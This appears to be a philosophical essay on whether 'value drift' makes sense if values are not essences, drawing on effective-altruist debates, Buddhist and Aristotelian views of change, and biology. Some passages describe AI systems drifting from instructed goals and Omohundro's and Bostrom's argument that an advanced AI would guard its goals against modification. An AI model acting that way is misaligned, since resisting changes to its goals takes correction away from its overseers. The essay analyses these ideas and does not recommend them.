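# Does "value drift" still mean anything if values are not essences?

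## What people mean by value drift

Value drift is change over time in what a person, a group or an artificial system values. The phrase seems to come from writing about artificial intelligence, where it was in use by 2008. It has since spread to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence how their money and careers can do the most good. A value here is whatever someone steadily treats as good or worth pursuing. To value something is to feel that it matters, judge that it does, and act accordingly. The bearer of a value is the person, group or system that values it, and the bearer must last through the change for the change to be its own.

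A typical human case is a donor who, at twenty-five, gives 10% of her salary to a charity that hands out malaria nets in countries she has never visited. She gives a little less each year, though she never decides to stop caring about distant strangers. By thirty-five she gives 2% and spends most of the difference on a house and her children. When friends bring up the charity, she speaks of it warmly and changes the subject.

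For the artificial case, suppose a company has an AI agent, a program that plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one, manage investments. The company instructs it to favour firms that cut their emissions. Its trades fit the instruction for some weeks, but then more and more of them favour profit over cutting emissions, although nobody has changed the instruction. Researchers now set up cases of this general kind in experiments. Westover and Khandelwal, who co-wrote a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagine a longer-lived agent whose long-term memory lets it learn on the job for months. Sometimes this agent reasons about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it finds that its attitude to a topic such as democracy has changed, and it cannot tell why.

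### Three definitions

In the value drift entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Dakara describes value drift as the idea that the values or goals of a person or an AI system can change over time, often in ways that nobody originally intended. Because of the word "often", the definition also covers changes that somebody did intend. Dakara's explanations are looser than the definition, because they describe changes that are not obviously changes of values. For people, the entry describes experience or outside influence causing *beliefs* to evolve, and for AI systems, it describes a shift in how the system interprets its goals.

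The EA Forum's *Value drift* page defines value drift without reference to intention, as change in the values of an individual or a community. Such change can be welcome, since people may grow wiser and adopt more sensible positions. It can also be unwelcome, and many people would recoil on learning that their future self had moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. A post on the same forum, *The EA movement's values are drifting*, applies the term to a community. It describes a research project in which a couple of effective altruists, asked what would make them leave the movement, named a drift in the movement's own values.

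A much narrower sense developed in effective altruists' writing about drop-out. *Empirical data on value drift* (Savoie, 2018) defines the term as people becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things. It explicitly excludes changes of cause, so someone who switches from donating a tenth of their income to an AI research institute to donating it to a malaria charity has not drifted.

Whether the donor has drifted under all three definitions depends on why she gives less, which her story so far leaves out. If she has come to care less about other people and more about her kitchen, she has drifted by all three. Suppose instead that she read about factory farms and now gives the difference to a charity for hens. She cares less about distant strangers relative to hens, which she used to ignore, so she has drifted by the EA Forum's definition and by Dakara's, but by Savoie's she has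 only changed causes.

Or suppose she read a report that the nets go unused, and is holding her money back until she finds a better charity. Her concern for strangers hasn't changed since she was twenty-five. She hasn't drifted by the EA Forum's definition or by Savoie's, but Dakara's remark about evolving beliefs seems to cover her case. Or suppose she spends a year thinking about what she owes to whom and concludes that her family comes first. For Dakara this would be drift, though of an untypical, intended kind. The EA Forum's page is compatible with the view that she has become wiser. By Savoie's definition she has drifted, whatever her reasons, because her altruism has weakened.

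The definitions differ most clearly if the story is reversed, so that she goes from giving a fiftieth of her salary to giving a tenth. This is just as much a change of values, and only the narrow definition excludes it from value drift.

### From self-modifying machines to lapsed donors

The AI literature, by contrast, began with an argument that a capable machine would *not* let its goals change. The argument relies on a distinction between terminal (or final) values, which an agent holds for their own sake, and instrumental values, which it holds as means to something else. For the donor, the survival of children is a terminal value and the supply of bed nets an instrumental one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early attempt to design AI systems that would benefit people, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a planet where which side of the road to drive on is a violent political issue. The Dexters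 want everyone to drive on the right, and the Sinisters want everyone to drive on the left. Both parties want as few accidents as possible, but they disagree about which side produces fewer. A Dexter who becomes a Sinister after seeing new accident figures has changed an instrumental value and kept the terminal one.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. If a donor's utility function assigns 10 to a child's recovery from malaria and 4 to a new sofa, and both cost the same, she pays for the child's treatment.

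Omohundro (2009) sets out the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. If it is powerful enough, it can rewrite its own software, and a rewrite affects everything it does afterwards. A rewrite that makes the system more efficient brings a permanent gain, but one that subtly shifts its goal will make it behave badly, by the standard of its present goal, throughout its future. The system therefore has reason to study itself before it changes anything, to make explicit any goals its designers left buried in the code, and to protect those goals. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against everything it originally wanted.

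Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the function stored in the machine is zero, and the system would then satisfy it best by overwriting it. A large function might take up so much storage that the system does better to delete the parts it never expects to use. And a system in conflict with others might add a preference for revenge, even when revenge harms the system itself, and let its opponents see this change, because a threat that the system really prefers to carry out deters them.

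The term "value drift" appears in the same year, in Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He expected that if researchers with shallow insight built an AI able to improve itself, it would do so haphazardly. Its changes would be improvements on the whole but might introduce value drift, until it became clever enough to guarantee the effects of its own modifications. Its values would then freeze forever. Drift here is a side effect of changes the AI makes for other reasons, and it ends when the AI locks in whatever values it has by then.

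Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument the form most people now know. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them, though it will revise its subgoals freely as it learns. Bostrom's list of exceptions is a little longer than Omohundro's and includes agents that have final goals about their own goals, such as to be motivated by compassion. He also observed that people fit this account poorly, since "We humans often seem happy to let our final goals and values drift." He suggested that this is partly because we do not know precisely what our final goals and values are, but he thought that people sometimes also change them knowingly. For example, someone who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

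Effective altruists adopted the term with a practical worry in mind. A person who plans to give money away in ten years can keep it in a savings account or in a donor-advised fund, which makes it very hard to spend the money on anything except charity. The savings account is about as good if altruism rarely fades, but if it fades often, the money may go on "a fancier wedding or a bigger house", as Savoie put it. To get some idea of the risk, Savoie considered 38 acquaintances who had been effective altruists five years earlier and judged that 21 had since become noticeably less committed. This was a convenience sample, which Savoie offered as better than nothing.

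A reader replied that the figures could not show value drift, despite the title. The term implies that a person's values matter less to them than before, but someone who moves to a new city and does less may care just as much and find it harder to act. Savoie accepted the distinction and proposed calling the first "value change" and the second "action change", but kept "value drift" as a catch-all for both. Soon afterwards, *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* (Meissner, 2018) limited "value drift" to internal changes in a person's value system or motivation, and used "lifestyle drift" for external changes in circumstances that make the values hard to carry out.

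Some effective altruists objected to borrowing the term from AI writing. One complaint was that it had meant deep, unintended changes of goal in a machine that rewrites itself, and that nothing like this happens to people. Applying it to a donor who buys a house, they said, makes an ordinary change of priorities sound alien and frightening. Another complaint was that nobody spoke of drift when a newcomer became *more* altruistic, so the word expressed disapproval while seeming only to describe a change.

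The second complaint seems right, at least about the narrow usage. The first is only half right. Like Yudkowsky's machine, the donor took a series of steps, each for its own sensible reason, and ended up somewhere she never aimed to be. But she has nothing like the machine's utility function.

### Having a value

That difference matters more than the alarming tone. In Omohundro's picture, a mature AI system has its values in a fairly literal sense, as a utility function stored in memory. All three of his exceptions depend on that function having a physical form that takes up space and that the system can overwrite or display. An engineer could copy it in January and again in June and compare the two files. Nobody has found a comparable record of values in the donor. Many current AI agents don't have one either. The operator's instruction is a piece of text, and what the agent does with it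 depends on a very large number of learned numerical settings, which include no explicit statement of a goal.

In ordinary speech, people describe the donor's value as something she had, like a ring, and gradually lost over ten years. This picture often rests on the idea of an essence. Strictly, an essence is a property that a thing cannot lose without ceasing to exist, as a triangle that loses a side is no longer a triangle. More loosely, it is a hidden inner nature that explains how something behaves, as when people say a man steals because he is a thief at heart. Someone who thinks of the donor in this looser way will take her early gifts as signs of a generous nature, and her later ones as signs that this nature has changed or weakened.

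One objection to talk of drifting values is that it is reification, which means treating a pattern, process or abstraction as if it were a separate thing. For example, someone who asks to have a whirlpool lifted out of a river and put in a bucket is reifying it, because a whirlpool is only water moving in a certain way. Gordon Seidoh Worley's essay *Let Values Drift*, dated 20 June 2019 on LessWrong's *Value drift* page, makes an objection of this kind.

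Someone who gives up the idea of a generous core can still say that the donor is generous when she isn't signing a cheque. Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a standing tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, which exists even when nothing triggers it. A glass on a shelf is fragile though nobody has dropped it. Similarly, the donor at twenty-five may have had a disposition to give whenever she heard of children dying of malaria, and she would have had it even while she was asleep. It is open to argument whether a value could be a disposition, a habit or some other kind of pattern, and whether such a thing can move from one place to another and remain the same thing. It is also unclear what drifts if a value is not a thing that a person has.

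## The argument that talk of drift rests on a mistake

Worley thinks it odd that anyone should worry about value drift. His first reaction, in *Let Values Drift*, is that drift is good if anything, because people change their values as they learn more and have longer to think. He then sets this reaction aside and asks what the phrase could mean. He warns his readers that he is still working the ideas out, and towards the end he admits to being a little lost in his own reasoning, so any tidy version of the argument involves some reconstruction. It goes roughly like this:

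1. People who say that values drift picture them as separate things, which start in one place and end up in another.
2. Nobody has such things. People have only habits of valuing, which show in what they repeatedly do.
3. A value, in the sense of a thing, is what an observer infers afterwards from many separate acts. It therefore lies downstream of the place where change happens.
4. Each act of valuing takes place in a moment and depends on the whole situation at that moment. Change is visible only from outside the moment, before it or after it.
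5. Anyone who judges that values have drifted is valuing something in making that judgement, and so has a motive for wanting present values to stay put.

Worley thinks the word "drift" treats a value like flotsam, which chance and intention carry from one place to another over the years. He doesn't think there is any such object to be carried. Nobody can take hold of altruism, he argues, or find it in the mind cleanly separate from other thoughts, unless Plato was right that abstractions exist in their own right. He therefore calls it a type error to say that someone possesses altruism. Programmers use that term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as dividing a name by a number.

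That leaves the act of valuing. Worley uses terms from control theory to describe it as the brain sensing that something is good, neutral or bad. When the donor sends money for bed nets, her brain senses that the act is good, which makes her a little more likely to do it again. After enough gifts, she has a habit. On Worley's account, people are talking about this habit when they say that she "has" altruism as a value.

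He uses the account to keep the phrase he has been attacking, redefining value drift as change in habits, or patterns of action, over time. He expects some exasperated readers to ask why they had to go so far to get back to where they started. The question is fair. The donor's habit of giving has weakened, so she has still drifted by this definition. The account removes only the idea that she once owned something and lost it. Anything more unsettling has to come from the claims about inference, moments and motive in the last three premises.

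### Having without possessing

The word "drift" probably doesn't commit anyone to the flotsam picture. People say that an accent drifts after someone moves abroad, though an accent is only a way of pronouncing words, or that a conversation drifted from football to divorce. Some people surely imagine a generous core that floats away or dissolves, but that idea isn't part of the word's meaning.

One commenter on the essay wrote that neither the everyday notion of values nor the notion in economics or ethics depends on values being basic ingredients of reality. An economist who infers a shopper's preferences from her purchases needn't suppose that the preferences are objects inside her. Worley replied that the ordinary notion of values, like those of belief and morality, covers a poorly constructed cluster of things, and that he was offering a more consistent notion to replace it. This is a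 milder criticism than his original one, because a word can cover a jumble of things even if nobody has mistaken a habit for an object.

Another reader complained that Worley himself used "value drift" for several different things, including changing one's priorities and working out one's values as one learns. Worley replied that the topic was already confused, and that exposing the confusion was much of his aim. He has a point, given how differently Dakara, the EA Forum and Savoie define the term.

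A commenter raised a stronger objection to the claim that nobody possesses values, which is that it proves too much. If people can't have altruism because they can't take hold of it, then they can't have beliefs, memories or skills either. By the same reasoning, books would contain no concepts, objects would have no colours, and the angles of a triangle would have no sum. A man can have good Portuguese even though nobody could remove it from his head and put it on a table, and he will gradually lose it if he doesn't speak it for ten years.

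Worley answered by distinguishing existence from reality. In his usage, a thing exists if an observer can pick out its pattern from everything else, while reality is whatever is there regardless of observers. He accepted that beliefs and colours exist in this sense, and added that some of them correspond to the physical world more neatly than others. Colour corresponds closely because it is tied to the behaviour of light, while the concepts in a book correspond poorly because nothing on the page looks like a concept without a reader's mind to interpret the marks.

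This is a large concession. If values exist in the way that beliefs and colours do, then saying that someone has one is not a type error, and whether the donor has altruistic values is the same sort of question as whether a man believes that his train leaves at six. Worley can still doubt how closely the word "value" matches anything in the donor's head, but that is a question of degree, and evidence about her head and her behaviour would help to answer it. Worley's second premise is also false of Omohundro's machine, which stores its utility function, so the premise can apply at most to people and to AI systems that don't store one.

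The premise also includes the claim that values are habits or patterns of action. A commenter called this an unjustified leap, because values that are not objects might instead be dispositions, judgements or emotions. Worley conceded the weakness and wrote that he could not yet describe his reasoning in a way that would persuade most people.

Worley also didn't keep to the definition. In a later exchange on the EA Forum, someone described growing less troubled by extreme inequality after living close to it, and Worley replied that the person's values probably hadn't changed, only the conditions in which they were expressed. That may be right, but if having a value is having a habit of sensing certain things as good or bad, a lasting change in what someone senses as bad ought to count as drift. Worley seems to have relied on the ordinary idea that a value lies behind a person's reactions and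 can stay the same while those reactions change.

### Drawings of continents

To explain the third premise, Worley writes that saying values drift is about as meaningful as saying the drawings of continents drift over geological time. This is sort of true, as long as one remembers what the drawings represent. He thinks people forget this more easily with the mind than with geography.

Continents do move, however. Europe and North America move apart by a few centimetres a year, and accurate maps of the Atlantic made over a long enough period would show it getting wider. The maps would not affect the land, but they would be good evidence that the continents had moved, and of how far.

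Values, on this account, are like a town's average July temperature, which someone calculates afterwards from a month of readings. The average isn't found in any single afternoon and doesn't make any afternoon hot. It can still rise, and if it rises for fifty years, the town's climate has changed. If values are summaries of many acts, a value can change only if the acts, or whatever produces them, change. That doesn't make it empty to say that the value has changed. Worley carefully says that values can't *directly* drift. Read strictly, this is true, but it is a weak objection to talk of drift.

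The comparison is more useful as a warning about evidence. Two maps of an unchanged coast can differ because one was drawn at high tide and the other at low tide. Similarly, people's accounts of their values can change when the values haven't, or stay the same when the values have changed. A researcher who relied on the donor's warm words about the malaria charity would wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

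The donor may also differ from a continent in another way. A continent's rock is still there between surveys, but her gifts are separate events, months apart, and each is over once the bank has paid it. It is therefore unclear what could be moving between them.

The fourth premise raises this question without answering it. Worley first says that actions are what really change, then withdraws the claim because calling it change requires a stable viewpoint from which to compare one action with another. A commenter summarized the passage as saying that it is hard to say what it means for an action to change, since actions don't persist. That much seems right. A gift in one March and a smaller gift the next March are two separate events, and neither has shrunk. For them to be stages in a single change, something has to connect them. The donor does, and perhaps some state of hers also lasts from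 one gift to the next, but Worley doesn't specify what that state could be.

Worley draws a broader conclusion, that change in actions exists but is not real, because it belongs to the map and not to the territory. If this argument works at all, it applies to every kind of change. We can tell that a tree has grown only by comparing its height at two times, and at any one moment it has just one height. The argument therefore gives us no more reason to dismiss worries about value drift than to deny that trees grow.

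The fifth premise is that whoever judges drift is already valuing. Worley thinks valuing shapes how people see things before they have put a thought into words, so that they naturally come to treat their present values as fixed points. Even if he is right, a biased judgement can still be true, as when a jealous husband turns out to have had good reason. The premise does show that someone has to judge the change from some standpoint. The donor at twenty-five and the donor at thirty-five may give different verdicts on the ten years between them, and Worley gives no reason for preferring either.

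### Whether to let them drift

None of this settles what anyone should do about drift. Smoking and brushing one's teeth are both habits, and most people would like to break the first and keep the second. If altruism is a habit too, the donor may have excellent reasons for keeping it up. And if valuing can never really change, as Worley suggests at his most radical, then she cannot let her values drift.

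Worley still gives advice on how to keep effective altruists altruistic later in life, and it is to let them drift. They hold their values because conditions in their lives caused them to, he says, and if those conditions change, "so be it". He thinks most people can't stay firm when conditions change, and he suspects that this protects them from overcommitting before they know what they are doing. He expects that a newcomer will probably replace each person who leaves. He also argues from autonomy that since most people would be troubled if racists arranged incentives to keep each other racist despite the evidence, they should be troubled if effective altruists do the same to each other. Worley says that most of this is beside his main point.

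He offers no figures for the claim about newcomers. The appeal to autonomy is better, but it covers only some cases. It counts against a group that manipulates its members to stop them following the evidence. A donor who gradually gives less to bed nets and spends more on home improvement has not found evidence against bed nets. And if at twenty-five she puts her savings into a donor-advised fund because she doesn't trust herself to give them away later, nobody is manipulating her, and respect for her autonomy seems to favour letting her do it.

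Worley's remark about conditions drew the sharpest criticism in the comments. One reader pointed out that it would apply to any value. People came to value honesty, or to care about not killing, because of things in their lives that might have gone differently. If that is a reason to give up one value, it is a reason to give up all of them, and the reader didn't want to become an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. The reader also accused Worley of relying on an unstated rule that people shouldn't try to preserve a value if they might easily have ended up with a different one. Someone who rejects this rule can accept that her values are an accident and still be glad she has them. The reader compared her to the winner of a race, who doesn't agonise over the possible worlds in which somebody else won.

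Worley replied that he wasn't claiming anything about what people should do, and that opposition to drift just looked to him like attachment to present values and fear of impermanence. But in the same reply he wrote that he wouldn't consider any value worth preserving against drift, because conditions will keep a value steady if it is useful and otherwise won't. This is hard to read as pure description, particularly since the title is an imperative. He also doesn't say what the value has to be useful *for*. Giving money to strangers abroad may never have done the donor much good, but it is useful for keeping children alive. That is a reason to keep giving only for someone who cares whether those children live.

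In some arguments, the origin of a value does count against it. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge values on the basis of their evolutionary origins, and Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine how such arguments bear on value alignment, the attempt to give AI systems suitable values. But a debunking argument has to show more than that a value has a cause, for instance that the cause would have produced the value whether or not there was any good reason to hold it. If the donor found out that she cares about malaria only because a hypnotist had drawn the disease from a hat, she might well reconsider. Reading about how children die of malaria could also have caused her to care, but that would give her no grounds for suspicion. Worley's remark about conditions applies equally to both cases.

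Another commenter objected that steering one's values is part of how they change. The commenter compared Worley's position to a familiar mistake about free will, that of thinking it pointless to argue with people because, if the future is fixed, they will change their minds or not regardless. The arguing may be what changes their minds. Similarly, if the donor sets up a standing order or keeps up with friends who give, she becomes one of the conditions that shape her habits. Advice to accept whatever the conditions produce doesn't help her decide which ones to create. Worley replied briefly that he had become less confused about values since writing the essay and still saw something unnecessary in the worry about drift. He thought he could now make a better argument for that view, but he was busy with other projects.

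He is more cautious about AI. He suspects that the wish to keep a superintelligent system's values from drifting comes at least partly from fear of change, but he grants that keeping them close to present human values may be a good plan, because it is probably better than trying something bolder and failing. He worries that designers who misunderstand what values are will build agents that pursue the wrong things. In reply to a comment that human values normally evolve, a reader argued that they evolve in human ways, whereas an AI system's values, if they drifted, would almost surely become alien and worthless to people.

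Another comment gives a reason for treating donors and machines differently. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument for protecting present goals matters only to the extent that the later self controls what happens. A very powerful AI system might control a great deal of the future. An ordinary person doesn't, and if her values are fairly common, other people will keep acting on them. This is a better defence of letting donors drift than Worley's, but the donor still has some stake in her future values because she controls her own salary, and whether she spends it on bed nets at thirty-five will depend on what she values then.

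### Incentives in place of values

In *Against value drift* (2019), another EA Forum post, Toon Alfrink also denies that lapsed altruists' values have drifted, but for a different reason. Alfrink holds that people follow selfish incentives, such as power, survival, prestige and the odds of having children, and that when someone leaves effective altruism, these incentives have usually changed. On this reading, a donor might give generously at twenty-five because her friends admire it, and spend the money on her kitchen at thirty-five because her neighbours admire that. She still wants admiration but now gets it in a different way.

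Many readers of the Forum accepted a weaker version. One contributor to another discussion there believed that most people who seem to have drifted have only moved into situations where a core drive, such as the drive for status or belonging, fits less well with effective altruism than it used to. If so, one practical response is for the movement to look at what it rewards. A commenter on Alfrink's post listed some selfish incentives that the movement already offers, including cash prizes for Forum posts and the reputation gained from donating to effective charities or working for the movement's organisations. The commenter saw nothing wrong with these incentives, as long as people acknowledged them and designed them well. Another commenter thought that a shortage of praise had already driven many people away.

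A commenter called technicalities challenged the full claim, that incentives explain everything, with three examples of people who acted against nearly every incentive they faced. Ignaz Semmelweis pressed doctors to disinfect their hands before delivering babies, and his colleagues ridiculed him for it. Irena Sendler smuggled Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. Sophie Scholl distributed leaflets against the Nazis, who executed her at twenty-one. Social incentives are a strange explanation for such acts when the strongest apparent ones were ostracism and the death penalty. The commenter meant to leave out religious believers, whose hope of heaven might count as an incentive, but Scholl was a devout Christian, so the other two are better examples.

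A defender of the post replied that even these people probably acted partly in the hope of later recognition, or for the approval of one or two people close to them, though mainly to do good. This last concession nearly settles the dispute, because technicalities read the post as denying that people have altruistic values at all, and the defender accepts that some people do. One can keep the strong claim by inventing a hidden selfish preference for every apparent exception, but that method could explain any behaviour, and another commenter asked Alfrink what evidence would ever change the view that people always act selfishly.

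Another difficulty doesn't depend on heroes. An incentive moves only those who care about what it offers. Admiration is an incentive for the donor because she wants to be admired, but it wouldn't motivate a hermit. So an explanation in terms of changed incentives assumes that she values certain things and has gone on valuing them. Alfrink still relies on values, but reduces them to a short list of selfish ones and assumes that these stay the same while everything else changes.

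Some commenters wanted to add less selfish reasons to the list. They thought people leave effective altruism for their families, for work that interests them more, or out of boredom. This is more believable, but it blurs the post's intended distinction between changed incentives and changed values. Once the child is born, Bostrom's reluctant parent has new incentives and a new final value. To say that only the incentives had changed would leave out the love the parent expected to feel.

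In the discussion of Alfrink's post, Worley suggested that people who fear value drift are really afraid that the world will start to change at random instead of filling up with what they want. He also wrote that someone who truly cares about altruism will keep choosing it until the world changes enough that they don't. By that definition, a donor who stops giving while the world stays much the same never truly cared, so her altruism can't have drifted. But a true altruism that lies behind a person's choices and explains them, and that only a change in the world could dislodge, is very like the hidden nature that Worley had set out to get rid of.

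## Why an essence could not drift, and what must persist instead

Treating a value as an essence, as Worley nearly does with true altruism, can mean different things, and most of them allow for drift.

Some people picture the donor's generosity as a separate object inside her. Others think of it as a hidden cause of what she does, as an underactive thyroid can be the hidden cause of tiredness. Still others believe that generosity makes her who she is, and that without it she would be somebody else.

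Generosity could drift if it were an object or a hidden cause, since both can change. Objects move, wear down and break, though nobody has found such an object. A thyroid gland can produce a little less hormone each year, and the patient slows down without knowing why. Drift is impossible only if generosity makes the donor who she is. In that case she can't exist without it, so she can't lose it, and a woman of thirty-five who no longer cares about strangers is a different person who now has the donor's name, job and bank account.

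Even this belief allows some change. A triangle can't lose a side, but it can become taller or flatter. If the donor has to care about strangers at least a little to be herself, she can go from giving 10% of her salary to giving 2% and survive. She would cease to exist only when she lost her last bit of concern, and it is hard to believe that so small a change could have that effect.

### Milk and curd

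Some eighteen centuries ago, the Buddhist monk Nagarjuna posed a dilemma about change in *The Fundamental Wisdom Of The Middle Way*. He argues that if things exist by having essences, they can't change, because "A change in essence could never be tenable." But an opponent asks what there is to become different if nothing has an essence.

He illustrates the puzzle with two examples. A young man doesn't grow old, because by the time he is old he is no longer a young man. An old man doesn't grow old either, since he is already old. And if milk itself turned into curd, milk and curd would be the same thing, and people ought to be happy to put curd in their tea, as the translator Jay Garfield points out. If curd is a different thing from milk, then one thing has merely followed another, and nothing has changed. By the same reasoning, the generous donor doesn't become ungenerous, because once she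 is ungenerous she isn't the generous donor.

Garfield thinks Nagarjuna denies only "inherently existent change" here, the kind that would happen to a thing whose nature is wholly its own. Milk still turns into curd in the ordinary sense. The argument does look like a denial of all change, and Garfield notes that another translator, Kenneth Inada, read it that way.

Garfield uses "essence" to translate the Sanskrit *svabhāva*. Westerhoff (2007), in *The Madhyamaka concept of svabhāva*, distinguishes two meanings of the word that matter here. In the first, *svabhāva* is a property that a thing can't lose without ceasing to be what it is. Heat is essential to fire in this sense, but not to water, which can be hot or cold. In the second, to have *svabhāva* is to exist without depending on anything else, whether causes, parts or a mind that picks the thing out. Westerhoff thinks the second meaning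 is more prominent in Nagarjuna's arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nāgārjuna*, he doesn't criticize the first at all. Yet Garfield relies on the first meaning when he explains the line about change by saying that a thing can't lose a necessary property.

The two meanings rule out different amounts of change. If an essence is a property that a thing can't lose, the thing's other properties can still change. Westerhoff imagines a world in which every piece of gold happens to weigh more than ten grams. Cutting a piece in half would make the gold lighter, but it would still be gold. If an essence is something that depends on nothing, it couldn't respond to anything. If the donor's generosity existed like that, no friend, report or baby could have strengthened or weakened it. It couldn't drift, nor could it have come from anywhere. Hardly anyone who worries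 about value drift thinks of values this way, since they worry because they think circumstances affect values.

Worley could reply that people see their values this way without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the *svabhāva* that Nagarjuna rejects as something people project onto the world automatically. It compares the effect to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. The donor might similarly agree that her generosity depended on her friends and her income, and still feel that it is a fixed part of her. That would support Worley's suspicion better than anything in the word "drift" does. It would explain why a change in one's values can feel alarming, but it wouldn't show that the change is unreal.

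### The man who learns music

Aristotle had offered a way out of the dilemma about five centuries earlier. In the *Physics*, he observes that when a man becomes musical, the man survives and the unmusical does not. He concludes that whenever something comes to be, there must be an underlying thing that becomes it. A sculptor who makes a statue starts with bronze that has no particular shape. Aristotle calls the bronze the subject, and its lack of shape is the opposite of the shape it will have. The bronze is still there in the finished statue, but the shapelessness is gone.

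Nagarjuna's examples seem paradoxical because each uses one name for a subject and its temporary condition. "Young man" names a man and his youth together. The man loses his youth as he grows old. Similarly, we don't need to say that "the generous woman" became ungenerous. We can say that the donor became less generous, since she persists while how much she cares about strangers varies.

Hofweber (2009), in *The Meta-Problem of Change*, makes a similar point about a candle that bends after a sunny day by the window. The candle is *numerically* the same, because there is one candle throughout, but *qualitatively* different, because its properties have changed. This distinction answers the familiar argument that change is impossible because a changed thing would have to be both the same and different. A subtler argument relies on the rule that nothing can have incompatible properties, such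 as being straight and being bent. Hofweber answers that the rule is a truth of logic only if it means "at the same time", which allows the candle to be straight in the morning and bent in the evening.

This answers the half of the dilemma on which nothing could change without an essence. Change requires a subject that remains numerically the same, but that subject can depend on any number of causes and parts. Aristotle's answer still includes essences, though. In his example, a man remains a man while he learns music, so his essence stays fixed while his musical skill changes. Values can drift if they are like musical skill, and drift is impossible only if they are treated as part of the essence.

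The answer also leaves open what makes the later subject the same as the earlier one. Bronze poses no difficulty, since the same metal is in the workshop all day. But the donor's gifts are separate events, and the previous section left it unclear what could connect one to the next. Nagarjuna discusses the similar problem of how an action that is over can bear fruit years later. One of his opponents compares the action to a seed, which is gone by the time the fruit appears but has produced a sprout that links them. Another compares it to a promissory note, which preserves the debt after the loan itself is over. Nagarjuna objects to these accounts insofar as they treat the action as a thing with an independent identity. Garfield suggests a simpler account, in which no past action lies dormant and each moment of a life results from all the moments before it.

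The gift in one March leaves the donor with a memory, a tax receipt and a place on the charity's mailing list, and these help bring about the gift the next March. A causal series of states, each growing out of the last, persists between the two gifts. That is enough to connect them, and no single ingredient has to be present throughout.

### Rabbits, moths and nitrogen

Biologists deal with such series all the time. The ancestors of today's rabbits, followed back far enough, were not rabbits, yet no generation in between differed much from its parents. In *The Effect of Essentialism on Taxonomy* (1965), the philosopher David Hull argued that this gradual change makes it impossible to define a species by a list of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. He thought the search for such definitions had held back classification for two thousand years. In *A Matter of Individuality*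 (1978), he proposed that a species is a single historical individual rather than a kind of thing. On this view, a species is a lineage that begins, changes and dies out, and a rabbit belongs to it as a part belongs to a whole.

A lineage can therefore change without its members sharing an essence, and even without any member changing. In 1848 a naturalist recorded a dark peppered moth in Manchester, where the moths had been pale. By the end of the century nearly all of them were dark. No moth had changed colour during its life, but dark moths had left more descendants because birds found them less easily on sooty trees. Similarly, if the members of a donor movement who cared most about malaria left, and newcomers who cared about other things replaced them, the movement's values would change even if nobody's own values did.

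Evolution could have happened even if species had essences, as Elliott Sober showed in *Evolution, Population Thinking, and Essentialism* (1980). Chemists can say that nitrogen is essentially the element with seven protons and oxygen the element with eight, yet physicists can turn nitrogen into oxygen. The nucleus they change stops being nitrogen, but what nitrogen is stays the same. A population could likewise leave one fixed kind and enter another.

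The same distinction applies to values. Someone may hold that generosity has an essence, in that nobody counts as generous without some concern for other people's good. This defines generosity but doesn't require the donor to stay generous. She would be unable to lose her generosity only if it were her own essence, which is a different claim, though the two are easily confused.

Sober thought that evolutionary theory also undermined the idea that each species has a natural state from which individuals depart only when something interferes. A modern biologist doesn't look for the natural height of a maize plant. The same genes produce tall plants in one field and short ones in another, and weather affects both heights, so neither is the plant's real one. The donor, too, had circumstances at twenty-five, including friends who gave and no mortgage. Yet people often suppose that she showed her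 real nature then, and that a mortgage and children later interfered with it. It may be more accurate to describe how her giving varies with her circumstances than to treat one set of them as revealing her real nature.

Hull's historical account has held up less well than his logical argument. In *The Creation of the Essentialism Story* (2006), the historian Mary Winsor argued that in the mid-twentieth century, biologists and philosophers, including Arthur Cain, Ernst Mayr and Hull himself, constructed the story that essentialism had long held biology back. In her view, naturalists before Darwin mostly classified specimens by comparing them with typical examples and looking for overall resemblance, and seldom relied on strict definitions. If she is right, biology still shows that a lineage can change without a shared essence, but it is a poor example of a whole profession misled by a metaphysical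 error.

### Whether people think values make us who we are

*The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, reports five experiments on which parts of the mind people treat as central to identity. In one, participants read about a man who had lost a single mental capacity after a brain operation, and judged how far he was still the same person. The loss might affect his memories, his ability to recognise objects by sight, or his moral conscience. Another experiment used imaginary pills that each permanently altered one trait, and a third asked people to imagine meeting an old friend after forty years. In all five experiments, people treated moral traits as the most important to identity. Memories mattered a fair amount, especially those with emotional or personal content, while basic perception mattered about as little as physical features.

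The same two researchers then studied real patients in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), surveying 248 people who had a relative with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia often damages social and moral conduct, while ALS mainly affects movement. Changes in a patient's moral character best explained whether the relative felt that the patient had become a different person. Memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. This is better evidence than responses to a story about a pill, because the relatives knew the patients and had to live with the changes.

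In three studies reported in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), however, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see someone's "true self" in a change for the better than in a change for the worse. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes were better, so they tended to find different true selves in the same person. Kevin Tobia found a related asymmetry in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), which used the story of a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull. People who read that the accident had turned Gage from kind to cruel were more inclined to say he was no longer the same man than people who read that it had turned him from cruel to kind.

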